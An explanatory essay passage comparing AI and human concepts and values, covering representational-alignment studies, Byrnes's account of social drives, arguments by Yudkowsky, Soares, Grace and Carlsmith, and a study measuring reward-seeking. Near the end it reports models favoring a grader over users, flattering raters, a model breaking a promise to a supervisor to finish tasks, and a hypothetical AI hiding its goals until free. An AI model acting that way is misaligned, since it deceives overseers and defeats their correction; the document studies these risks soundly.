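| Mind | Substrate | Architecture | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living person | Neurons | Human | A human life |
| Exact upload | Chips | Human | A human life, then a digital one |
| Degraded copy | Chips | Human, with parts missing or wrong | Whatever survives of a human life |
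| Brain-inspired AI | Chips | Partly human | Whatever its builders choose |
| Language model | Chips | Foreign | Human writing, then feedback and tasks |

An exact upload would at first lose only the biological substrate, along with consciousness if that depends on biology. If such uploads had ordinary human values, running on chips wouldn't by itself be a reason to expect an AI's values to be alien. A degraded copy would also lose parts of the brain's architecture, and the cases of brain damage suggest that the effects could range from trivial to disastrous.

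A brain-inspired AI has no person's memories or upbringing, and its builders might also leave out the innate social drives that people are born with. Zanichelli and colleagues write that some people hope AI built more like us would be easier to align with human values. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one co-author of their report describes becoming less confident of this, given how fast AI is developing. Even without that time pressure, the system's training could be a problem, since an AI with a brain-like design that had learned only from factory robots might have less idea of fairness than a language model.

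A language model doesn't have the architecture of a human brain, but it is trained on a great deal of human writing. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of that person would remember the event or tell you that it couldn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

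Today's models are much easier to create in one respect, because training them doesn't require reconstructing a particular person. Millions of people have written about being treated unfairly, and a model trained on their accounts can learn what the accounts have in common without recovering any one person's childhood. But many different minds could produce the same writing, however much of it there is, so the writing alone doesn't determine which of those minds a model will resemble.

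Carlsmith thinks we may need to pay attention to human-like psychology in language models too, because developers form an assistant's character from patterns in human text. If so, the assistant is like an upload in that it has a partly human character and is in a very unusual situation. Developers may want it to accept retraining and shutdown, which would be ethically troubling to ask of a human. It has also learned about death only from people, who die once, and it would have to work out whether "death" applies to the end of a conversation, the retirement of a model, or neither.

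## How close AI concepts are to human concepts

Language models are the one non-human mind in that range that researchers can test at length today. Researchers compare the judgments that a model's and a person's concepts produce, because they can't directly compare patterns among billions of numbers with patterns among neurons. For example, they might ask someone to rate how similar each pair of 50 animals is, which gives a table of 1,225 ratings. A model answers the same questions, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two tables, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

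Researchers can compare human and AI concepts by checking which things each treats as similar, without knowing how either represents them internally. A person might think of a seal as a wet animal that barks, while a model represents it as a list of numbers. But if both place seals closer to walruses than to penguins, and agree about most other pairs, they organize these animals in much the same way. Researchers call the degree of match representational alignment. Many studies use a variant in which people and models are given three items and pick the odd one out, leaving the two they treat as most similar.

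### What counts as close

A model's correlation with people means little until you know how well people correlate with each other. Suppose two people's tables correlate at 0.60 on average, and a model's table correlates at 0.48 with a typical person's. The model then reaches 80 percent (0.48 / 0.60) of the human-to-human baseline.

Many studies compare the model with the average of many people, which flatters it. Averaging cancels out individual quirks and leaves the pattern that people share, which is easier to match than any real person. Suppose researchers average the tables of 20 people whose quirks are unrelated to each other. The same model would then correlate with the average at

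0.48 / √(0.60 + 0.40/20) ≈ 0.61

One person would score about 0.76 against the average of 20 others, and the model's 0.61 is again 80 percent of that. Although 0.61 is slightly higher than the 0.60 between two people, it doesn't show that the model is closer to people than they are to each other, because a person would also score higher against the average than against one other person.

A comparison can also be too harsh on the model. The averages of two separate groups of 20 people correlate at about 0.97, because averaging removes nearly all the individual quirks. No single person could get close to that figure, and the model looks much worse when compared with it.

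| What researchers compare | People | Model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with individuals | 0.60 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Individuals with the average of 20 people | 0.76 | 0.61 | 80% |
| People with individuals, but the model with an average | 0.60 | 0.61 | 102% |
| Two group averages, and the model with one of them | 0.97 | 0.61 | 63% |

The model is the same in every row. Published studies use several of these comparisons, so their percentages can't simply be lined up.

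### Color

Color is a useful test because some people see it differently from others. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of how different the two colors in a pair looked, using 93 colors. The raters were 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the study could compare only groups, not individuals. In one set of comparisons, the ratings of two groups with typical vision correlated at 0.88, those of two color-blind groups at 0.91, and those of a typical group and a color-blind group at 0.66.

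A correlation of 0.66 can hide an important difference. The two kinds of group agreed about the broad arrangement of colors, but reds and greens were close together for the color-blind people. The researchers therefore added a harder test, in which a computer removes the names of the colors and tries to match them using only the distances. It is like having two maps of the same country with the town names erased. If the distances agree well enough, you can still work out which dot is which town. The computer looks for the matching that makes this sum, over all i, j, k and l, as small as possible:

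Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the difference between colors i and j as one group sees them, D′_kl is the difference between colors k and l as the other group sees them, and Γ_ik is the weight the computer gives to matching i with k. A matching scores badly if it pairs two colors that look alike to one group with two that look very different to the other. Between groups with typical color vision, the computer matched an average of 51 percent of colors to the same color in the other group, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Between typical and color-blind groups, it matched 3.8 percent.

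An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared the same people's ratings with those of two OpenAI language models, which were given each color as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with those of people with typical vision, compared with only 0.57 for color-blind people's ratings. The gap was larger in the matching test, where 91 percent of colors matched for GPT-4 and under 8 percent for the color-blind group. The older GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.62, but only 12 percent of colors matched. A standard formula for color differences had a correlation of 0.71 and matched 4 percent, so a fairly high correlation can come from something much simpler than a humanlike idea of color.

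On this measure, GPT-4 was closer to most people than some people are. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 was closer to people than they are to each other, because the 91 percent comes from an average of all 426 people and the 51 percent from groups of 128. The instructions also told the models that people had described the colors, so GPT-4 may have been using what it had learned about human color vision, much as a blind person can report that bananas are yellow.

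### Objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a much wider range of items in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They took 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that 12,340 people had answered about 1,854 common objects and put them to two models from 2023. GPT-3.5 read a description of each object, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs. The researchers then used a statistical method to reduce each set of answers to 66 dimensions, which are properties, such as being an animal or being food, that together explain most of the choices.

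People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions, if a correlation as low as 0.2 counts as a match. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. The human dimensions with no counterpart mostly concerned appearance, such as "red," "white" and "tubular." The models had finer categories instead, including vegetables, headwear and frozen treats. GPT-3.5 may lack dimensions for appearance partly because it was tested on short descriptions, and a short description of a fire engine needn't mention its color. But Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

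Duan and Lupyan found that people differ in this way too, but the models seem to give more weight to category than most people do. This affects which features of a fire engine the models emphasize, but either model would probably still find one if asked.

Models trained only on images fail in nearly the opposite way. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them with odd-one-out questions at different levels of generality. On questions that tested where a category ends, most models gave the most common human answer 82 to 94 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On questions that compared things from broadly different categories, they gave it only 36 to 57 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 percent, and two people agreed 62 percent of the time. One standard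 model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because the pictures had similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

The researchers then trained one model to imitate human judgments and trained the other models on a huge number of judgments it generated. The other models' scores on the broad comparisons rose to between 66 and 69 percent, higher than the 62 percent between people. This comparison again favors the models, because they are scored against the most common human answer. If 70 percent of people choose the whale and 30 percent the penguin, two random people agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always chooses the whale matches the most common answer every time, even though it disagrees with 30 percent of people.

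The training also improved the models at tasks other than imitating people. They got better at learning a new category from a single labeled picture in 32 of 40 tests, and they handled unusual images better. This modestly supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it suggests that human categories are useful to a very different kind of learner. The support would be stronger if most of the tests hadn't required the models to recover categories that people had chosen.

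### Taste, touch and movement

If concepts depend on having a body, language models should do worst on bodily concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). Four models rated each word on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities such as how exciting a word is, six covered the senses, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of different body parts.

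This study compared individuals with individuals, which is the fair baseline. Across four models and seven scales unrelated to the senses or movement, the researchers found no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons that the model was less like a person than another person was. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those results came from GPT-4, which also had the same result on all seven of the other scales. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and the models trained on images did better mainly on scales related to vision.

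An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), shows the size of the difference. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad a word's meaning is correlated with people's average ratings at over 0.90, but the correlation was 0.58 for ratings of how much the word involves the feet or legs.

This gap may be easy to narrow. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model further training on people's ratings of 2,358 words. This raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged 1,572 English words, based on ratings for the senses and movement, from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers.

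But training on questions and answers improved the model's ratings far less. The model may have learned mostly how people use a rating scale, which would be a smaller change than acquiring a new idea of smell. Either way, these results show that a mind without a body can learn from a few thousand examples to describe bodily experience much more as people do.

### Justice, theory and other abstract concepts

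Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a larger difference by asking a more open-ended question. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the instructions from an experiment in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. They then sorted the answers into categories. For "justice," a person might list a courtroom and the anger of being blamed for something they didn't do, while a model might list word associations such as "fairness" and "law." Across 293 nouns, the models gave far more word associations than people did and far fewer answers about emotions and other inner states.

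The researchers also checked whether people and models gave each kind of answer for the same nouns. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with other words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The human figures compare groups, so a single person would fall short of them too. Still, the gap is very wide, and larger models did no better.

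The same models did much better when asked directly. They rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they associated each word with emotion, morality or other people. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. Two small Google models also had features, or patterns of internal activity, that tracked human ratings on most of the scales. Strengthening a feature linked to social life increased the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points.

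So the models had the information but made little use of it unless asked, like the blind people who could name the colors of fruits but didn't sort by them. For an AI that acts on its own, this could matter more than its ratings. It may answer as well as anyone when asked whether closing a factory would upset people, but if nobody asks, it might plan the closing without considering that. Listing a noun's associations is very different from planning, though, and a model that lists few emotions could still consider them when a decision depends on them.

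### Whether models converge as they improve

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which claims that as AI models improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either should end up representing that world.

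Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. Few representations work well for many tasks, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger models are also better able to find the ones that work, and training tends to favor simple solutions. As evidence, they showed photographs to vision models and captions to language models, then checked whether each photograph had the same nearest neighbors as its caption. The overlap grew as the language models got better at predicting text. But it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot.

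This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the evidence here is that models match each other. Later work supports extending the match to people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when language models work out which concept is meant, their representations converge on a shared structure that doesn't depend on the context. This structure predicts people's judgments and resembles their brain activity patterns.

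Other results count against the idea that the world by itself forces good models to converge. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models with different training arranged the same pictures quite differently, and became much more alike only after learning from human judgments. If the idea were right, the models should have converged without those judgments, though perhaps they weren't yet good enough.

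For abstract nouns, Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from different companies matched each other much better than they matched people. This is likely because the models have similar designs and learn by predicting much of the same text, which rewards knowing which words go together. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that any mind would form the same concepts. It would be stronger evidence if the systems had learned from separate sources and if better systems also matched people more closely.

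### Images that fool models but not people

An image classifier is a network that labels pictures. When it correctly labels a photograph as a dog, someone who can inspect the network can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would make that label less likely. If they make all these changes at once, the network may confidently label the picture an ostrich, although it looks the same to a person. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial images.

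*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), discusses what these images show. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took them as evidence that classifiers hadn't learned the concepts behind the labels. A 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. On that account, the network has learned something true about pictures of dogs that differs from what people learned.

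This is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it suggests that the world contains useful patterns that people don't use. It also shows that similarity tests can miss differences between minds, because they use ordinary words and photographs. Two minds can agree about every ordinary photograph of a dog and still disagree about an unusual one that somebody has searched for. An AI looking for the best way to satisfy an instruction is also searching, so it might be more likely than chance to find cases where its concept differs from ours.

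However, the comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because nobody can inspect a human brain closely enough to calculate which changes to a picture would fool it best. If they could, they might find pictures that make us see an ostrich too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions already fool us, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack intelligence.

They call a mind's intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" otherwise. A system can be outwardly familiar because it acts as we would, but inwardly strange because it produces that behavior differently. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in different animals and works differently in each. We should expect a strange intelligence to achieve superhuman results on some tasks and make odd errors on others that look easy to us. It would be a mistake to infer from one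 odd error that the system is unintelligent, or from one good test result that it is broadly like a person.

They also call AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered, stranger even than an octopus, which has a body and needs to find food and mates. This seems right about AI's origins and inner workings but more doubtful about its concepts, because a language model, unlike an octopus, has been trained on what millions of people wrote about ideas such as justice. On many similarity tests, the models come fairly close to people. But these tests mostly measure how familiar the models seem from the outside, and they provide much less evidence about whether the similarity would hold in situations unlike the tests.

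### Whether any of this reaches reflective concepts

Yudkowsky worries most about reflective concepts, but most of these studies used colors, household objects or single nouns. The closest measure to his example, "easy to understand," is Xu and colleagues' imageability scale, which rates how easy something is to imagine. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at only 0.26, but GPT-4's did at 0.91.

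That result is striking because imageability is defined by what human minds find easy to imagine. But in the published study's sample instructions, GPT-4 was asked how exciting "human beings think" each word is. If the instructions for imageability were similar, GPT-4's ratings reflect its knowledge of what people find easy to imagine, not what "easy" means in its own reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on Yudkowsky's prediction that AI concepts match human ones less well for action than for nature, and least well for reflective concepts. The models in the published study by Xu and colleagues did worst on movement, which fits his view of action, but they did better on feelings and imagination than on the senses. When Chlapanis and colleagues let models list whatever came to mind, inner states were among the things the models mentioned too little. The same models did fairly well on a question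 that didn't mention humans and asked how strongly they themselves related a word to emotion or thought. But a model trained on human writing may answer such a question as a person would.

These tests also measure how concepts relate to each other more than where their boundaries lie. The company owners' problem was about the boundary of "accept." A model could relate "accept" correctly to "tolerate," "welcome" and "refuse" and still apply it to something that would horrify the owners. None of these studies compared how people and models sort unfamiliar cases of consent, manipulation or accepting correction, so they leave the central claim about reflective concepts largely untested.

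Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could write several hundred borderline cases, such as a salesman who tells only the truth but waits until a customer is most tired. They would ask many people and several models whether each case is manipulation, without mentioning what humans think. They would then measure how often each model agrees with individual people and how often people agree with each other, for both reflective and ordinary concepts. If Yudkowsky is right, agreement between models and people should fall relative to agreement among people as the concepts become more reflective, and fall further for cases nobody has written about.

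## How a mind's design shapes what it values

A model could agree with people about all those borderline cases and still have no objection to manipulating anyone. A foreign mind architecture is dangerous only if it affects what the mind wants. Some researchers think kindness depends on inborn drives, which an AI won't have unless someone builds them in. Others think people learn most of their values from examples, and a language model could do the same.

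AI researchers may understand drives less than any other part of a mind's design. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, they have largely mastered how to design a network's layout and how it should learn from errors, but have barely explored which signals it should learn from. The essay suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific signals to learn from.

### The drives behind kindness

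In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out almost random and learns from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It sends reward signals, for example when a hungry person eats. Byrnes thinks a few of these signals make people care about each other.

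A reward for being liked is harder to explain than a reward for eating. Suppose a friend tells you that someone you admire thinks you're funny. You understand this using concepts your cortex has learned. Which neurons represent those concepts depends on the life you've had, so your genes can't contain a rule that triggers a reward when those particular neurons fire.

Byrnes proposes a way around this problem:

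1. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I'm thinking about another person."
2. Other cells learn which thoughts usually accompany that signal, and can then switch it on themselves. It therefore also comes on when you merely think about a friend, much as you might get nervous when someone says there's a spider behind you.
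3. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes your brain ignore what your own body feels. The part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the person you're looking at, so if Zoe looks unhappy, it represents unhappiness. Cells that learned to recognize your own unhappiness now respond to hers.
4. The hypothalamus combines this with a setting for whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good and her distress feels bad. For an enemy, it's the other way around.

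The effect is stronger when the interaction matters more to you, so your boss's mood affects you more than your neighbor's. As a rough formula:

reward ≈ importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative for someone in distress.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone turns to face you or says hello, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you, so you learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he calls this Approval Reward. He suggests it probably fires thousands of times a day, including when you only imagine what your friends would think. That would explain why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching.

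In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says that praise and treats alone can't make a child lastingly kind, because he thinks a learned desire lasts only while rewards keep supporting it. If parents taught a child to share by handing out candy, the wish to share should fade once the candy stopped. He thinks kindness lasts because a social drive in the child's own brain keeps rewarding it. That drive can also lead people to ignore a friend's suffering, since the easiest way to stop feeling bad about it is often to think about something else.

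Byrnes is confident about his division of the brain and the first two steps, and fairly happy with the third. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the cells that would track friends and enemies. Experiments show that rats free trapped rats only when they feel friendly toward them. This fits his circuit, but he admits that the helpful rats might just find a happy squeak rewarding.

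The claim that approval matters has better support than this particular mechanism. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped norms spread. Byrnes also guesses that the cells that respond to other people's feelings are in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. If so, damage to this drive might explain the cases of the two people injured in infancy, but a general problem with learning from reward and punishment would explain them about as well.

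### Imitation without the drives

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes someone with no social drives who sees a man waiting in line for ice cream. The observer would learn that the man wants ice cream and how to get it, but wouldn't want to join the line unless they already wanted some. Byrnes thinks most of us find this hard to imagine because we like to fit in. Even so, we imitate selectively. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, but probably not because someone you despise does.

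A language model writes what it predicts a person would write next, and it can do this without wanting to imitate anyone. It can therefore produce the kind of behavior that human drives cause without having those drives. Byrnes thinks today's models do this to some extent. In *6 reasons*, he answers "Beats me" to the question of whether this will last as models become more powerful.

Byrnes is much more worried about systems that learn mainly from reward. Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want you to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them. Programmers could try to give it something like Approval Reward, but nobody knows how. The robot also wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society, so the same drive might have different effects. In *Why we should expect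 ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that systems that search for any effective way to reach a goal are ruthless by default. If such a system had the goal of making someone happy, it might drug them.

Much therefore depends on how far training by reward displaces what a model learned by imitation. Byrnes gives a partly invented example of a model asked for a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after learning from ratings and 30 percent after training on tasks with checkable answers. Measured in orders of magnitude, pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement, but the later training made success 300 times more likely. If training by reward can do that for proofs, it might also make a rare kind of bad behavior common, even though pretraining provided nearly all of the ability.

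One commenter on the 2026 essay reasonably objected that a system that starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it gets better at planning, and pursue few of them ruthlessly. Byrnes doubts that the influence of human text would last through centuries' worth of learning and discovery without people. That may be right, but it applies less to a model that people keep training and correcting.

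### Curiosity as one solution among several

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues against the hope that an AI would develop human values because they are useful. Any capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand. People do this partly because they feel curious, enjoy finding things out, and think well of themselves for it. An AI could instead calculate what information is worth. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that an odd patch of soil hid something worth $2,000, looking would be worth $20 on average, so the AI would dig if digging cost less than $20.

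Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if the best discoveries are ones nobody could have valued in advance, an AI could notice how often apparently pointless investigations have proved useful and set aside some effort for them. It might always check a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but check discolored soil only when that took little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is especially efficient. For centuries, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and many students now find the real explanation boring.

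Engineers have built a crude form of artificial curiosity. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and several universities rewarded game-playing agents for encountering things they had failed to predict. This often worked well, but a television showing unpredictable pictures could distract an agent from exploring the rest of a maze. The reward met the same general need as human curiosity but gave the agents rather different tastes.

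Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom. They imagine an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might take a million years and a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. It would know that a person would find this tedious, but it wouldn't care. They think friendship and honor also serve purposes in humans that an AI could achieve in other ways. An AI that cooperated only because it had calculated that it would benefit would have no reason to continue once the benefit ended.

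This is a strong argument that usefulness alone won't give an AI human values, but an AI could still get them from human text. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs without "some seed of care" for human values wouldn't grow to care about them, but allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. They add that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. But they also argue that a mind devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become one devoted to happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued curiosity for its own sake would want to keep it. The AI would have a reason to drop its curiosity only if it were an urge the AI didn't endorse, or if other goals mattered more.

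### How far off learned values would be

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more optimistic about learning. She uses d for the distance between the humanlike goals that developers try to give an AI and the goals it ends up with on a particular occasion. If people also learn their values largely from examples, she argues, then a similar process produces the differences between people, and we might expect d to be about as large as those differences. Developers could probably make the AI's learning more accurate than a person's if they wanted to, she adds, because d shrinks with more data. So far, she says, what AI has learned seems close to the real thing, as with what faces look like.

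More data removes some errors better than others. In the simplest statistical model:

d² ≈ b² + s²/n

Here n is the number of examples, s is the random error in each one, and b is a bias that all of them share. Suppose s is 10. With no bias, d falls from 1 with 100 examples to 0.1 with 10,000. With a bias of 3, it falls only from about 3.2 to 3.0. If the people who rate an AI's answers tend to prefer flattery, the AI will learn to flatter more reliably from ten thousand more ratings. Better examples would help, but someone would have to notice the bias first.

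Grace also describes a case where d could be almost anything. Training might accidentally produce a system with goals of its own that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers want until it is free to pursue its own. Such a system would give the right answer to every example, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't expose it. Grace thinks d is plausibly very small if developers avoid creating such a system.

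Her argument works only if people learn their values largely from examples. Byrnes thinks we mostly learn facts from examples, and that our drives determine what we want to do about those facts. If he's right, an AI could see more examples of kindness than any child and still make an error that children don't.

### What twin studies can show

Twin studies seem like a good way to test this. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude, researchers put the extra similarity down to genes. Suppose identical twins' attitudes correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.40. The standard estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, is:

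2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40

Another 20 percent would come from growing up in the same home. The remaining 40 percent would come from everything that makes even identical twins differ, including mistakes in measuring the attitude.

In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to American twins' opinions on issues such as school prayer and property taxes. They estimated that genes accounted for about 53 percent of the differences in overall conservatism, and a shared upbringing for about 11 percent. For party affiliation, genes accounted for about 14 percent and a shared upbringing for about 41 percent. So people seem to learn which party to support largely at home, but their general political outlook seems to depend more on their genes.

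Kindness shows a similar pattern in children. In 2006 the psychologists Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin reported on more than 9,000 pairs of twins, using parents' ratings of how helpful and considerate the children were. At age two, genes accounted for about 32 percent of the differences and a shared home for 47 percent. By age seven, the figures were 61 and 3 percent. These estimates assume that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect kindness, an assumption critics doubt.

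Byrnes explains differences between adults more by the strength of their innate drives than by their childhoods, and cites research on heritability as his main reason. This is reasonable, but heritability can't show whether everyone's kindness rests on a shared drive, because it measures only how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. Genes build hands with five fingers, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low, because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. Likewise, if everyone had exactly the same drive to be kind, it would add nothing to heritability.

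Shared lessons don't show up in the differences between people, for the same reason. Nearly all of those children had parents who told them not to hit people. If every child learned this, it wouldn't explain any of the differences between them, however much it affected their behavior.

The twin studies weaken Grace's comparison somewhat, because they mean that slightly different learners get different values from similar examples. If genes account for 40 percent of the differences in a value, at most 60 percent come from learning and everything else. The typical difference between people from those causes would then be about 77 percent as large as the total, since √0.6 ≈ 0.77. People's errors in learning would therefore be smaller than the full spread of human values, which might seem to help Grace's case. But an AI may be a very different learner, and twin studies can't show how much its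 values would differ as a result, because they include no one who lacks what all people share.

### Having the concepts before the motives

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored people with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, either directly or by helping relatives. Yet almost nobody wants to maximize this fitness for its own sake, and people use contraception without feeling that they have failed. An AI might likewise want something quite different from what its developers rewarded.

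Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution misses an important difference in timing. Evolution had no way to make our ancestors want genetic fitness directly, since people had no concept of it until recently. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before its developers do much to shape its motives. When they reward honest answers, the model already has the concept of honesty, so Carlsmith thinks that concept is more likely to become part of its motives.

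Evolution may also have aligned humans better than people usually assume. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that people pursue status over the long term and use their intelligence to work out what it requires in many different settings. Status is fairly abstract, and what earns it varies enormously. Byrnes's circuit could explain how people come to pursue it without any inborn concept of status, since a reward for other people's approval would teach someone what impresses the people around them.

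Carlsmith concedes that a model can know what honesty means without being honest. Having a concept early also helps only if training picks out the right one. A model that has read about honesty has also read about students who write whatever the examiner wants to see. A high rating for an honest answer fits "be honest" and "please whoever is rating me" equally well. The two motives lead to different answers only when the rater wants something dishonest or makes a mistake.

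Carlsmith's evidence for optimism is mostly about behavior. Fairly simple training has produced models that behave well in many situations unlike those they were trained on. When models behave badly, he writes, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognize, such as completing a task. He thinks people who count strange failures as evidence should also count the many cases where nothing strange happened. Still, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of today's models would look alien if we really understood them, and that the same will be true of more powerful models.

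### Motives that grow during training by reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to seek reward from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Ordinary tests can't easily show this, because a model that cares about users and a model that cares about its score will act the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

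The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy got documents that said the reverse. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is how often a copy uses style A, the measure is:

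gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows users scores −1, and one whose style doesn't depend on either scores 0. Telling the models only about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a helpful model might treat the grader's preferences as the users' preferences too.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points while it was learning from reward and before any safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results from 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions favored the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little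 across versions, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they had read.

Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, but it couldn't complete the work without it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so only 9 percent of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version had already broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the experiment mainly shows that it would usually keep its promise if it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

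This is good evidence that training by reward can strengthen a motive that developers didn't intend, but the models hadn't had the safety training that developers normally give before release. The rise was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The method seems fairly sound, since it usually identified whom the researchers had deliberately trained a model to serve. But it can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

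The experiment also doesn't show that the motive came from outside human text. Pretraining ended before this run began, so more human text can't explain why later versions followed the grader more. But the model had probably read about many employees who tell the boss what she wants to hear. Reward may have made an ordinary human motive unusually strong, or created a new motive that resembles it. Researchers could learn more by removing stories about exams, bosses and inspections from a model's pretraining text, then training it with the same rewards. If it still learned to follow the grader, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

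### What each account predicts

| Account | A model trained mostly on human text | The same model after much more training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: human kindness needs innate drives | Often acts kindly, because it imitates people who have the drives | Grows more callous, unless its builders add something like those drives |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: an AI can meet the same needs in other ways | May value some human habits for their own sake | Relies more on its own ways of meeting those needs |
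| Grace: people and AI both learn values from examples | Errs about as much as people differ, and less with more data | Stays close if the examples are good, unless it conceals other goals |
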